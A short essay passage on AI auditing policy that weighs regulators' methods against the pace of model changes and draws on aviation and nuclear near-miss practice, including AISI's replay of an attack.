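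AI developers also change their systems too often for a process like Colorado's. Brundage and colleagues warn that these changes can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks. A company could keep citing a clean report on a model it had since altered, which might be worse than having no report.

This argument is convincing against copying the regulators' institutions, with their filings, long consultations and annual questionnaires, but weaker against copying their methods. Maryland and Britain both got results by comparing prices. Much of the delay elsewhere came from missing data and unsettled definitions, and an AI auditor can try to address both in the contract before starting work.

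But better records and clearer thresholds do little about a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. Aviation and nuclear power are more useful models for that. Brundage and colleagues note that industries like these treat near misses as early warnings and study them before anyone gets hurt. AISI did the same kind of study when it replayed the Mythos 5 attack, which caused no known harm.
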